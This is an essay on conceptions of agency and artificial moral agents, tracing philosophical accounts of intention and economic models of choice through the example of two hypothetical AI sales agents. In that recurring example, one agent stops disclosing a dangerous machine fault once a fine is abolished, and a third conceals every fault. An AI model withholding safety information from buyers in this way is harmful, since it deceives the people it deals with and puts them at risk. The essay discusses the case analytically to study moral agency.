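# Conceptions of Agency and Artificial Moral Agents

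## What it means to ask whether a machine is a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be subject to duties, praise or blame. Most adult humans are moral agents, but infants, dogs and thermostats are not. An artificial moral agent is a machine or program that is a moral agent, or that somebody proposes to count as one. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a machine can be a moral agent and what would count as evidence that it is one. The dispute matters in practice because companies now deploy language-model agents, whose actions can hurt people. These agents are large language models set up to pursue tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

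The question is difficult partly because the word "agent" means different things in different fields. In economics an agent is anyone who makes a choice, such as a shopper, a firm or a government. Economists also use the word more narrowly in the principal-agent model, which describes how one party (the principal) gets another (the agent) to act in its interest when it cannot observe everything the agent does or knows. The legal meaning is close to this narrower one. A legal agent has authority to act for someone else, as a solicitor does when settling a claim for a client, and lawyers want to know when the agent's acts bind the client. In computer science an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. Philosophers start from a being with the capacity to act, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* they usually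 mean the capacity to act intentionally.

The gap between the last two uses came up repeatedly at a symposium that the AI consortium IVADO held in May 2026. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt to them but pursue goals that other people assign, whereas philosophers have in mind a being with ends of its own. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, cautioned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, since biology and upbringing shape human ends too. He preferred to ask which capacities AI systems have rather than whether they are "really" agents. On this scheme, minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour with some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to step back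 from one's beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons. Questions of moral status and responsibility mostly concern intentional and rational agency, so calling a program an agent in the computer scientist's sense does not settle them.

### Two sales agents

Suppose two AI agents sell machinery for a manufacturer. Each has information that a machine in stock has a dangerous fault, and both tell the buyer in the same words. One, the fine-sensitive agent, does so because its company's expected fine for hiding the fault exceeds the gain from silence. The other, the harm-sensitive agent, does so because the buyer could be hurt.

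While the fine is in force, nobody can tell the two agents apart by comparing their transcripts. Once the government abolishes the fine, the fine-sensitive agent stops mentioning the fault, but the harm-sensitive agent still mentions it.

### Behaviour and action

Fire burns a log, ants build a nest and a person knits a sweater. All three are active in some sense, but a long tradition in philosophy sets the knitting apart because it is intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the distinction with Wittgenstein's question of what is left of raising an arm once we take away the arm's upward movement. A sleeper's arm can also go up because somebody tickles them, and although the movement may be the same, only raising the arm is an action.

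On the standard conception, established by the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, the missing element involves intention and reasons. An intentional action is something an agent does for a reason, rather than something that merely happens in or to it. The same event can also be described in several ways. A person who flips a switch may intentionally turn on the light and unintentionally alert a burglar. Similarly, a sales agent's message warns the buyer, lowers the chance of a sale and adds a line to a log file. An observer who has only the message does not yet know which of these, if any, the agent was doing intentionally.

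Finding a reason that would make sense of the behaviour is also not enough, because the agent may not have acted for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Davidson's view with the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants both a haircut and a cream soda, which Gus also sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but Larry went for the haircut. The same distinction applies to the sales agents. The fine-sensitive agent may well have the information that the buyer could be hurt, since a forecast of the fine might depend on it, but it does not act on that information as a reason to protect the buyer.

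One way to find out which reason was at work is to ask what would have happened if the circumstances had been different. Suppose Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it been bland, but would have refused it had it been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Philosophers still argue over what makes such "would have" statements true (Davidson thought that the operative reason has to be a cause of the action), but the method carries over directly, with abolishing the fine corresponding to making the asparagus bland.

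Removing the fine is also only half of the test. An agent that still discloses defects without the fine might be protecting the buyer, protecting the company's reputation, or following a fixed rule to list every defect. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would also have to vary the danger, for instance by using a fault that is embarrassing but harmless, and then vary the prospect of repeat business. The story stipulates the harm-sensitive agent's reason, but somebody has to establish a real machine's reason.

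### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent needs more than the general capacity for action. Toddlers can act, since they reach for things because they want them, but Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that they are not moral agents because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. Semler describes part of what else is needed as responsiveness to moral reasons. This requires an agent to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as counting for or against an option, and be able to change its decision accordingly. Semler illustrates the difference between the first two requirements with a man choosing a way home, where the short route would injure a bystander. The man might recognize that the injury is morally significant and still not count it as a reason against taking that route.

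The fine-sensitive agent may still be a moral agent, even though it appears to stop at the first component. A human salesperson who admits to faults only for fear of fines is a poor moral agent, but still a moral agent, because they could treat the buyer's safety as a reason and fail to. Semler makes a similar remark about psychopaths, who on one reading are simply bad moral agents. Moral agency is a capacity, and one motive on one occasion is weak evidence about a capacity. The contrast between the two sales agents therefore primarily shows a difference in why they acted. Whether the fine-sensitive agent is a moral agent depends on whether anything about the buyer's safety could have moved it.

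A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* ties this to the possibility of wronging it. For example, a person who hurts a dog for no good reason wrongs the dog, and does not merely upset its owner. Dogs and infants are widely thought to be moral patients without being moral agents. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, doubts that there can be moral agents that are not also moral patients, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Semler is more open to the idea. If being a patient requires consciousness and being an agent does not, which is disputed, then a machine could have obligations to people who owed it nothing. Whether the sales agents could do wrong by staying silent is therefore a separate question from whether it would be wrong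 to delete them.

### Duties, blame and competence

Even when moral agents are distinguished from moral patients, "moral agent" has several meanings. Semler notes that Haksar's definition does not separate being accountable, having moral duties and being open to praise and blame. Gary Watson, a philosopher of responsibility, instead defines moral agents as those who can act competently in moral matters. For present purposes, the term can mean a bearer of duties, a fit target of blame, or a competent moral actor. An ordinary adult is all three, which is why everyday speech needs only one term.

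Having moral duties, being morally competent and being a fit target of blame do not always go together. The best-known example is Susan Wolf's case of JoJo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* recounts. JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, becomes the same kind of ruler, and tortures his subjects because he wholeheartedly wants to. What he does is wrong, so he seems to have a duty to stop. But his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong, and Wolf argues that blaming him may therefore be unfair. If so, JoJo has duties but is neither competent nor a fit target of blame. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, reply that his cruelty expresses his judgments about other people and that this is enough for blame. The disagreement matters for machines because training, like an upbringing, could leave a system unable to recognise a whole class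 of wrongs.

Some theories make emotions such as guilt and resentment central to responsibility. On those theories, a machine might reliably recognise moral reasons and act on them, yet still not be an appropriate target of blame.

Moritz Schlick proposed an undemanding standard in 1930, holding that a responsible person is someone whose behavior punishment and reward can influence. The fine-sensitive agent meets this standard because it responds to penalties as the legislature hoped. The harm-sensitive agent is the worse candidate, at least where this fault is concerned, because the fine makes no difference to what it does. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject the standard. R. Jay Wallace objects to a later theory of the same kind. He argues that blame is directed at someone for a past wrong, whereas influencing behavior is about future results and may involve anyone whom the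 response might affect. In exceptional cases, it could even make sense on such a theory to treat an innocent person as guilty.

Legal liability does not settle whether a machine is a moral agent either. Hornsby (1998) observes in *Philosophy of action applied to ethics and law* that the law of negligence, recklessness and strict liability makes people answerable for effects they did not bring about intentionally. A court could hold the manufacturer liable for a software sales agent's silence without forming any view of the program's reasons.

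Research on language models also distinguishes outward conduct from competence. UAB Reporter (2026), describing a *Nature* paper by Google DeepMind scientists and academics, explains that moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The two sales agents show equal moral performance while the fine lasts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as a facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Moral competence still falls short of full moral agency as defined in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which requires bearing responsibility as well as acting for moral reasons.

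### The economic model and two kinds of rationality

The economic model of agency describes an agent as having coherent preferences, choosing the option with the highest expected utility (the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and changing its choice when payoffs change. An incentive is a reward or penalty that changes an option's payoff, as the fine does. In the modern version of the model, utility is a number that represents a preference and need not measure pleasure or profit. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for a simple ranking. Preferences must be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it ranks x at least as high as z. If both conditions hold, one can assign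 numbers to the options so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the agent ranks x at least as high as y. The conditions do not specify what the agent prefers.

Philosophers would call the model's standard structural rationality, which is coherence among an agent's preferences, beliefs and intentions, whatever their content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to buy groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. This combination is incoherent whether or not the groceries are worth buying. Substantive rationality requires having ends that there is good reason to have, as well as suitable means to them. A person who stakes their life savings on a horse race may be coherent and still have strong reasons not to do it.

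The philosopher Stephen Darwall showed why the two should be kept apart. Suppose Jo is set on murdering Jay as violently as possible and thinks that only a cleaver will do. If Jo does not intend to use the cleaver, Jo is incoherent, but it would be odd to conclude that Jo has a good reason to use it. Darwall therefore separated the demand for coherence from any claim about what one has reason to do, and he treated the rule of maximising expected utility in the same way. Not everyone accepts the split. John Broome reserves the word "rationality" for coherence alone, and Ralph Wedgwood argues that the two kinds are ultimately the same. But Darwall's example is hard to answer, and it also applies to the machinery sales agents. Both can be fully coherent, and so can a third that prefers buyers to be injured and efficiently conceals every fault.

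Testing for coherence is still useful because a lack of it is informative. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of moral violations and had each model choose the worse one, in twelve sets of comparisons per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking under a lenient criterion, which required the model to favour the higher-ranked violation at least half the time. When the threshold was nine times in ten, only 8 sets passed. Presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging over all the sets hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five models appear to share nearly the same orderly moral hierarchy. The researchers switched reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the first word-fragment of the answer, so the results may not hold for a model that deliberates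 first. Still, when no ranking fits a model's choices, it is hard to argue that the model was weighing moral values by how much they matter. An orderly ranking would not show that it was, because, as Wasson and colleagues stress, a process with no moral content could also produce one.

### Three questions

The economic model of agency can describe the harm-sensitive agent. If an economist writes the buyer's safety into its utility function, both agents maximise expected utility and differ only in their preferences. That may be all a regulator needs to work out how large a fine will secure disclosure. A buyer deciding whom to trust after the fine has gone needs to know what the preferences are, and perhaps also whether "preference" is the right word for what moves an agent that takes someone's safety as a reason. Calling the model false is a much stronger claim than saying it leaves these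 things out, and the two claims need different arguments.

Other accounts of agency add intention, acting for reasons, endorsing one's own motives, keeping to plans or responding to moral considerations. To justify an addition, philosophers must identify a difference that a list of preferences and payoffs would miss and explain why it matters for duty, blame or competence.

Finally, the accounts call for different evidence about a machine. On Schlick's view, a record of how the machine responds to rewards and penalties is enough. If moral agency requires responsiveness to moral reasons, an investigator has to keep the payoffs constant and vary the morally relevant facts, preferably in situations unlike any in the training data. If it requires real beliefs and intentions, behaviour may not be enough. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models have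 no such states, however closely their behaviour resembles that of agents. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, thought that observable features such as goal-directedness and long-term planning were adequate indicators of the kind of agency that matters for governance. Hattiangadi and Maharaj could therefore agree about everything in the two sales agents' transcripts and still disagree about whether either program was an agent.

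## The economic model of the agent, 1938 to 1979

Economists built the economic model of agency over about forty years, and many of them were trying to assume less about the mind. Nineteenth-century economists had explained purchases by utility, meaning satisfaction, but nobody had found a good way to measure it. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, describes how economists of the 1930s and 1940s restated their theory in terms of preferences, which seemed to remove utility for good. Almost at once, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought back a numerical utility to deal with uncertainty.

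### Revealed preference

In 1938 Paul Samuelson, a young economist at Harvard, proposed to base the theory of consumer choice on what people buy. He argued that once economists stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, it no longer explained anything. They could say that a shopper bought tea because it had more utility than coffee, but their only evidence was the purchase.

Wong recounts that Samuelson first offered three postulates and soon noticed that the third implies the other two. Economists now call the third postulate the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper who buys basket x when a different basket y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. Under the axiom, such a shopper never buys y when x is affordable. In symbols, let p be the prices when the shopper buys x, q the prices when the shopper buys y, and p·x the total cost of x at prices p. If p·x ≥ p·y,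 then q·x > q·y.

Suppose apples and loaves both cost 1, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys 6 apples and 4 loaves. A basket of 4 apples and 6 loaves would also have cost 10, so the shopper has revealed a preference for the first basket. A week later the shopper buys the second one. If apples have gone up to 2, this is consistent with the earlier preference, because the first basket now costs 16 and the second only 14. If loaves have gone up to 2 instead, the first basket costs 14 and the second 16. The shopper could have had the preferred basket for less, which violates the axiom.

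With three or more goods, a shopper can obey Samuelson's weak axiom for every pair of baskets and still reveal a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out such cycles, whatever their length. Given some technical conditions, a shopper who obeys it buys exactly what somebody maximising a utility function would buy.

An economist can therefore test whether shoppers choose consistently without asking them anything, but only if prices or budgets vary enough. For example, as long as the fine for hiding a fault stays the same, an economist would attribute the same preference to both sales agents.

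### Expected utility

A shopper usually knows what is in the basket, but a sales agent that hides a fault does not know whether the regulator will find out. To handle such uncertainty, von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) described options as lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, their formula is formally identical to one by the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and their main contribution was to derive it from conditions on preferences. In the form that textbooks now use, the agent's ranking of lotteries must be complete and transitive, as already defined, and must meet two further conditions for any lotteries L, M and N:
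- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 at which it is indifferent between M and a gamble that yields L with probability p and N otherwise.
- Independence: the agent ranks L at least as high as M exactly when it ranks "L with probability p, otherwise N" at least as high as "M with probability p, otherwise N", for every probability p above 0.

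Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, this is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The proof shows where the numbers come from. Suppose that hiding the fault gains the fine-sensitive agent's company 100 and that the fine is 1,000. The best outcome is to hide the fault and get away with it, for a gain of 100. The worst is to hide it and get caught, for a net loss of 900. Disclosing it, for a gain of 0, is in between. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as disclosure. If that gamble has a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, the utility of disclosure is 0.9.

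Independence then lets an economist replace disclosure with that gamble wherever it appears. A lottery with equal chances of disclosure and the best outcome becomes a gamble with a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 chance of the best outcome and a 0.05 chance of the worst. The same steps reduce any lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery for which it is higher.

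The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. So if one agent assigns something a utility of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.8, it doesn't follow that the first cares about it more. The function does reflect attitudes to risk. An agent with a utility of 0.95 for disclosure is more cautious than the one above, because it won't gamble without a 95 per cent chance of getting away with it.

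Economists did not accept the theory immediately. Samuelson attacked it in 1950 but supported it by 1952. *Retrospectives* (Moscati, 2016) traces his change of mind through his letters with the theory's defenders. The dispute was over the independence condition. The economist Maurice Allais and the statistician Leonard Savage clashed over it at a colloquium in Paris in 1952, and *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) revisits their disagreement. Allais's best-known example has two choices. The first is between one million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, with nothing otherwise.

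Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of five million in the second. No utility function fits both. The options in each pair share an 89 per cent chance of the same result (a million in the first pair, nothing in the second), and without that shared part the two choices are identical. Savage himself gave the inconsistent answers at first, but on reflection he decided that he had made a mistake and changed one of them. His response makes sense if the axioms are a standard for reasoning well, but it would not defend them as a theory of what people actually choose.

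### Savage and subjective probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern mostly took the probabilities as given. But a sales agent does not know the true chance of an inspection, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) Savage showed how to do without that knowledge. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar idea in 1926.

Savage's agent chooses among acts, each of which has a consequence for every way the world might turn out. Hiding the fault, for example, leads to a fine if an inspector comes and a gain of 100 if not. Savage's central axiom, the sure-thing principle, resembles independence. If two acts have the same consequences when an event does not occur, the agent's preference between them depends only on their consequences when it does. He proved that an agent whose preferences meet all his axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, with a utility function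 u and a single probability P(E) for each event E. An act that yields x₁ in event E₁, x₂ in event E₂ and so on has expected utility P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + ….

An observer can thus infer an agent's degrees of belief from its bets. For example, the sales agent might choose between a prize if an inspector comes and the same prize if somebody draws the one red ball from an urn of ten balls. If it chooses the urn, it treats an inspection as less than 10 per cent likely. The axioms do not require this estimate to be accurate, so an agent can satisfy all of them while being almost certain that no inspector will ever come.

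The inference also depends on the prize being worth the same to the agent whatever happens, as Robert Aumann pointed out in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation might rather bet on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are even, because money would mean nothing to him if she died. An observer who ignored this would wrongly conclude that he thought she would probably survive.

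In *Rationality under uncertainty*, Zappia sees continuity between Samuelson's 1938 work and Savage's, since both tried to keep introspection and psychological assumptions out of their axioms. Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (1988) describes the theories of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Ramsey and Savage as the standard models of rational decision under uncertainty. AI researchers later adopted much of this framework.

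### Choosing "as if"

The theorems establish that a utility function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but not that the agent stores the function or calculates with it. Many critics nevertheless objected to economics because people do not calculate this way. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) responded to the old complaint that economists treat a person as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". He argued that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether its assumptions are realistic.

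Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots well by supposing that the player knew the relevant formulas and solved them instantly. Nobody believes players do this, but they would not be experts unless they somehow reached much the same result. Friedman also imagined predicting the density of leaves on a tree as if each leaf were seeking sunlight. He thought firms similarly behave as if they were maximising expected returns, partly because those that stray too far from this lose money and close.

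The distinction between representing choices and computing them can matter for prediction. Suppose an engineer builds two programs that disclose a fault whenever the chance of detection exceeds 0.1. One multiplies probabilities by payoffs, and the other consults a table written when the fine was 1,000. The same utility function represents the choices of both. If the government doubles the fine, the first program lowers its threshold to 0.05 at once, while the second keeps using 0.1 until somebody rewrites the table. Competition might eventually drive out companies with obsolete tables, but until then their programs could keep making the wrong choice.

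Friedman allowed for this point. He compared economic theory to the formula for a body falling in a vacuum, which works well for a ball dropped from a roof and badly for a feather. He insisted that a hypothesis must include an account of where it works. His defence is therefore strongest for familiar choices that practice or competition has already shaped, and it gives much less support to predictions about a new kind of agent in a new situation.

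Economists and philosophers still disagree about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourism, on which preferences and beliefs merely redescribe behaviour, from mentalism, on which they are as real as electrons, and defend mentalism. Moscati, in *Behavioral and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that even models meant to be more realistic posit mental steps too demanding for people to carry out, so economists should treat these models, too, as accounts of choices only. On the behaviourist view, an observer who finds that expected utility fits a machine's choices has learned everything there is to know about its preferences, whereas a mentalist would also want to examine the machine's internal workings.

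### Becker's offender

Gary Becker applied the model to lawbreaking, which earlier writers had often put down to bad character, inheritance or upbringing. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by using the same time and resources in other ways. On this view offenders need not differ from other people in their basic motivation, since a difference in benefits and costs is enough. He added that the approach does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. His formula for the expected utility of an offence is

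EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the offender's gain and f the money equivalent of the punishment.

For the fine-sensitive agent, Y is 100 and f is 1,000. If the company cares only about expected money, silence is worth

p(100 − 1,000) + (1 − p)(100) = 100 − 1,000p.

Disclosure is worth 0, so silence is the better choice only while the chance of detection, p, is below 0.1. Silence is worth 50 when p is 0.05 and −100 when p is 0.2. Under this formula, a convicted offender keeps the gain. If the court also confiscates the 100, silence is worth 100 − 1,100p and is better than disclosure only while p is below about 0.091.

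The harm-sensitive agent fits the formula too, because Becker defined Y to include "psychic" as well as monetary income. If this agent minds the prospect of injuring the buyer as much as losing 150, then Y is 100 − 150 = −50, and silence leaves the agent worse off even when detection is impossible. Critics later asked whether a model that can accommodate any motive this way explains anything.

Becker's main aim was to work out how much a society should spend on enforcement. He looked for the policy that minimises the total loss from crime,

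L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO.

Here O is the number of offences, D the net damage they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and bpfO the social cost of the punishments. The factor b is about 0 for fines, because somebody else receives the money, and above 1 for prison, which also costs taxpayers.

If offenders care only about the expected fine, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and fining each one more. A 1 per cent chance of a 10,000 fine deters the sales agent as much as a 10 per cent chance of a 1,000 fine. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, accepted this arithmetic as a first approximation but pointed out a problem with heavy punishments. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand. Penalties have to rise with the seriousness of the offence so that offenders have a reason to choose a lesser one.

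Judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity does. Becker showed that in his formula this holds only if offenders like risk. He cited early work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven felonies across American states, which found that offences fell as either the probability or the severity of punishment rose, and that probability usually had the larger effect. But Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that a larger effect of probability does not imply a liking for risk if convicted offenders also lose their gain. In the version with confiscation above, raising p by a tenth lowers the value of silence by 110p, while raising the fine by a tenth lowers it by only 100p, even though the agent is neutral towards risk.

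### Hidden effort and the principal-agent model

Becker's regulator can investigate and find out whether somebody broke the law, but an employer often sees only results. A salesperson who sold nothing may have been lazy or unlucky, and a manager's expensive office may or may not have helped the business. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, used this problem to explain how companies are owned and financed. They defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to it.

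If a manager who owns a whole company sells 40 per cent of it, a perk that costs the company 100 will then cost the manager only 60. Outside investors expect the extra spending, so they pay less for their shares. Jensen and Meckling used the term agency costs for what the parties spend on monitoring the agent and on guarantees of good conduct, plus the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those best for the principal. Eisenhardt, in *Agency Theory*, separates this conflict of goals from the problem that the two parties may have different attitudes to risk.

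Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, put both problems into one mathematical model, extending work by James Mirrlees. The agent chooses an effort a, which the principal cannot see. Effort and luck together produce a result x, which both can see. The principal sets a pay rule s(x) and keeps the rest. The agent's utility is U(s(x)) − V(a), the value of its pay minus the burden of its effort. The principal looks for the pay rule and effort that give it the highest expected utility, subject to two constraints:

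- Participation: the agent's expected utility must be at least what it could get elsewhere, or it will turn the job down.
- Incentive: the effort that the principal is counting on must be the agent's own best choice under the pay rule.

Suppose that effort costs a sales agent the equivalent of 10 and raises its chance of making a sale from 0.3 to 0.8. It receives a wage w whatever happens and a bonus b if it makes the sale. With effort it expects w + 0.8b − 10, and without effort w + 0.3b. It will make the effort only if

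w + 0.8b − 10 ≥ w + 0.3b,

which gives 0.5b ≥ 10, so the bonus must be at least 20. At exactly 20 the agent is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it then does what the principal wants. The wage drops out of the calculation, since the agent gets it either way. If effort raised the chance of a sale only from 0.3 to 0.4, the bonus would have to be at least 100, because the agent would earn it so often by luck or miss it despite trying.

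The wage affects whether the agent takes the job. With a bonus of 20, the agent expects w + 16 − 10 = w + 6. If its best alternative is worth 0, it will accept any wage down to −6, which means paying 6 for the job. Employers can rarely charge for a job, and if the lowest possible wage is 0, the agent ends up 6 better off than elsewhere. This surplus can stop the principal from paying for worthwhile effort. Effort costs the agent 10 and adds, on average, half the value of a sale, so the two parties together gain whenever a sale is worth more than 20. But the principal must pay an expected 16 in bonuses to induce that effort, so it gains only if a sale is worth more than 32.

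This example ignores risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that when the agent is risk-neutral, the principal gains nothing from monitoring its actions, because a suitable division of the proceeds solves the problem. When the agent dislikes risk, a bonus has an inherent drawback because it makes pay depend on luck. Holmström illustrated this trade-off between incentives and risk with a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract in his numerical example would pay a flat 1/4 and require an effort of 1. When the owner cannot see it, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the time until the machine breaks down. The repairman then makes half the effort, and a weighted measure of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

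Holmström also proved that any further information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if the contract uses it. For example, an employer might compare a salesperson's results with those of rivals in the same market to filter out some of the luck.

### What the model is good for

Economists built these theories for practical and mathematical purposes, not to judge character. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, observed that the name of the subject suggests maximising. He recalled A. C. Pigou's joke that nobody would think of employing an economist to run a brewery, and noted that economists had only recently begun to claim that their theory was useful to businesspeople and officials. Becker's and Holmström's theories were useful in this way. A legislator can use Becker's theory to set a fine. Holmström's explains why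 accident insurance should leave the customer to pay part of each loss, since full cover would weaken the customer's reason to take care.

The model works best when the analyst can measure the main payoffs, the agent has had time to learn them, and the question is how behaviour will shift when one of them changes, as when a regulator raises a fine. Its predictions get worse when much of what matters is hard to measure. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) describes Holmström's move from models narrowly focused on pay for performance to a broader view of incentives, in which employees have several tasks and firms rely heavily on means other than money. A sales agent that earns a bonus of 20 for each sale and nothing for checking the machines has a reason to neglect the checks. A regulator might conclude that the agent does not care about safety, when its employer has simply paid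 it to focus on sales.

*The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (Moscati, 2023) describes how prospect theory and other later theories superseded expected utility as a description of human choice, partly in response to patterns like the one Allais found. These patterns count against the claim that people's choices fit the axioms, but they do not refute Savage's claim that people's choices should fit them. Both claims can hold even though people do not calculate expected utilities. A critic who argues that the model misdescribes agents therefore has to specify which claim they dispute.

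The figure of 150 above for the harm-sensitive agent's aversion to injuring a buyer was made up. For a real agent, an economist would have to estimate it from the agent's choices, perhaps by raising the gain from silence until the agent stopped disclosing the fault. The economist would then check whether the estimate predicted the agent's choices about a different fault and a different buyer.

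## Intention, reasons and the will, 1957 to 1978

An economist who knows how much a sales agent would give up to protect a buyer can predict much of what the agent will do. While economists were refining such predictions, philosophers of action were asking what makes it true that an agent did something on purpose, and for one reason rather than another. Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Harry Frankfurt gave the answers that most later work starts from. Davidson had also worked on the economists' side, spending part of the 1950s measuring utility in a laboratory.

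### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe, a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein, published *Intention* in 1957. Wiseman writes in *G. E. M. Anscombe* that Davidson called it the most important work on action since Aristotle's *Ethics*.

Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question still applies if the agent answers "For no reason", but not if the agent answers "I didn't know I was doing that". A man who hasn't noticed that he is standing on a hose may be standing there intentionally, but he isn't intentionally standing on the hose.

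The question also separates intentions from predictions. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and a doctor who asks why wants to know the cause. "I am going for a walk" expresses an intention, because it makes sense to ask what the walk is for.

Asking "Why?" repeatedly brings out the order in an action. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves a handle up and down. He moves it to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's tank with poisoned water, and fills the tank to kill the people in the house. He performs one action with several descriptions, and each answer to "Why?" gives his aim in doing what the previous description mentions. He may also be making the pump click without noticing, and under that description his action isn't intentional.

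People usually know what they are doing without watching themselves to find out. Anscombe called this non-observational knowledge, and she saw that it does not by itself make a movement intentional. Someone whose leg jerks as they fall asleep knows without looking that it moved, but not what made it move. A person who kicks a ball knows both that they are kicking it and why.

Anscombe's most famous illustration is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if the shopper's list says butter and he has put margarine in the basket, he has made a mistake in what he did, and he corrects it by changing what is in the basket. If the detective has written butter, the mistake is in his record, and he corrects the list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that philosophers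 now call this a difference in "direction of fit". Anscombe thought that an agent's knowledge of their own intentional action is like the shopper's list.

It is hard to see how anyone could know what is happening in the world this way. A woman writing with her eyes shut can't tell whether the pen has run out of ink. Anscombe rejected the reply that the woman knows only her intention. Ozaltun's *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* quotes John McDowell's reading, on which people have this knowledge only if they are really doing what they say they are doing. Davidson later raised a different difficulty. A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may doubt that the tenth is legible. If it is, he made it intentionally without knowing that he was doing so. Knowledge therefore seems too strong a requirement for intentional action, at least when success is uncertain.

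A preference ranking shows that an agent puts disclosure above silence, but it leaves out the descriptions under which the agent acts and the agent's non-observational knowledge of what it is doing and why. Suppose someone asks the harm-sensitive sales agent why it is mentioning the fault, and it rereads its transcript and infers the most likely motive. Its answer may be correct, but the agent inferred it from observation, as the detective would.

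### Davidson on reasons as causes

When Davidson began writing on action, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude." On this view, the sentence makes sense of the kneeling by placing it in a familiar pattern, much as the rules of chess make sense of a move, rather than by naming a cause. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn this consensus with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

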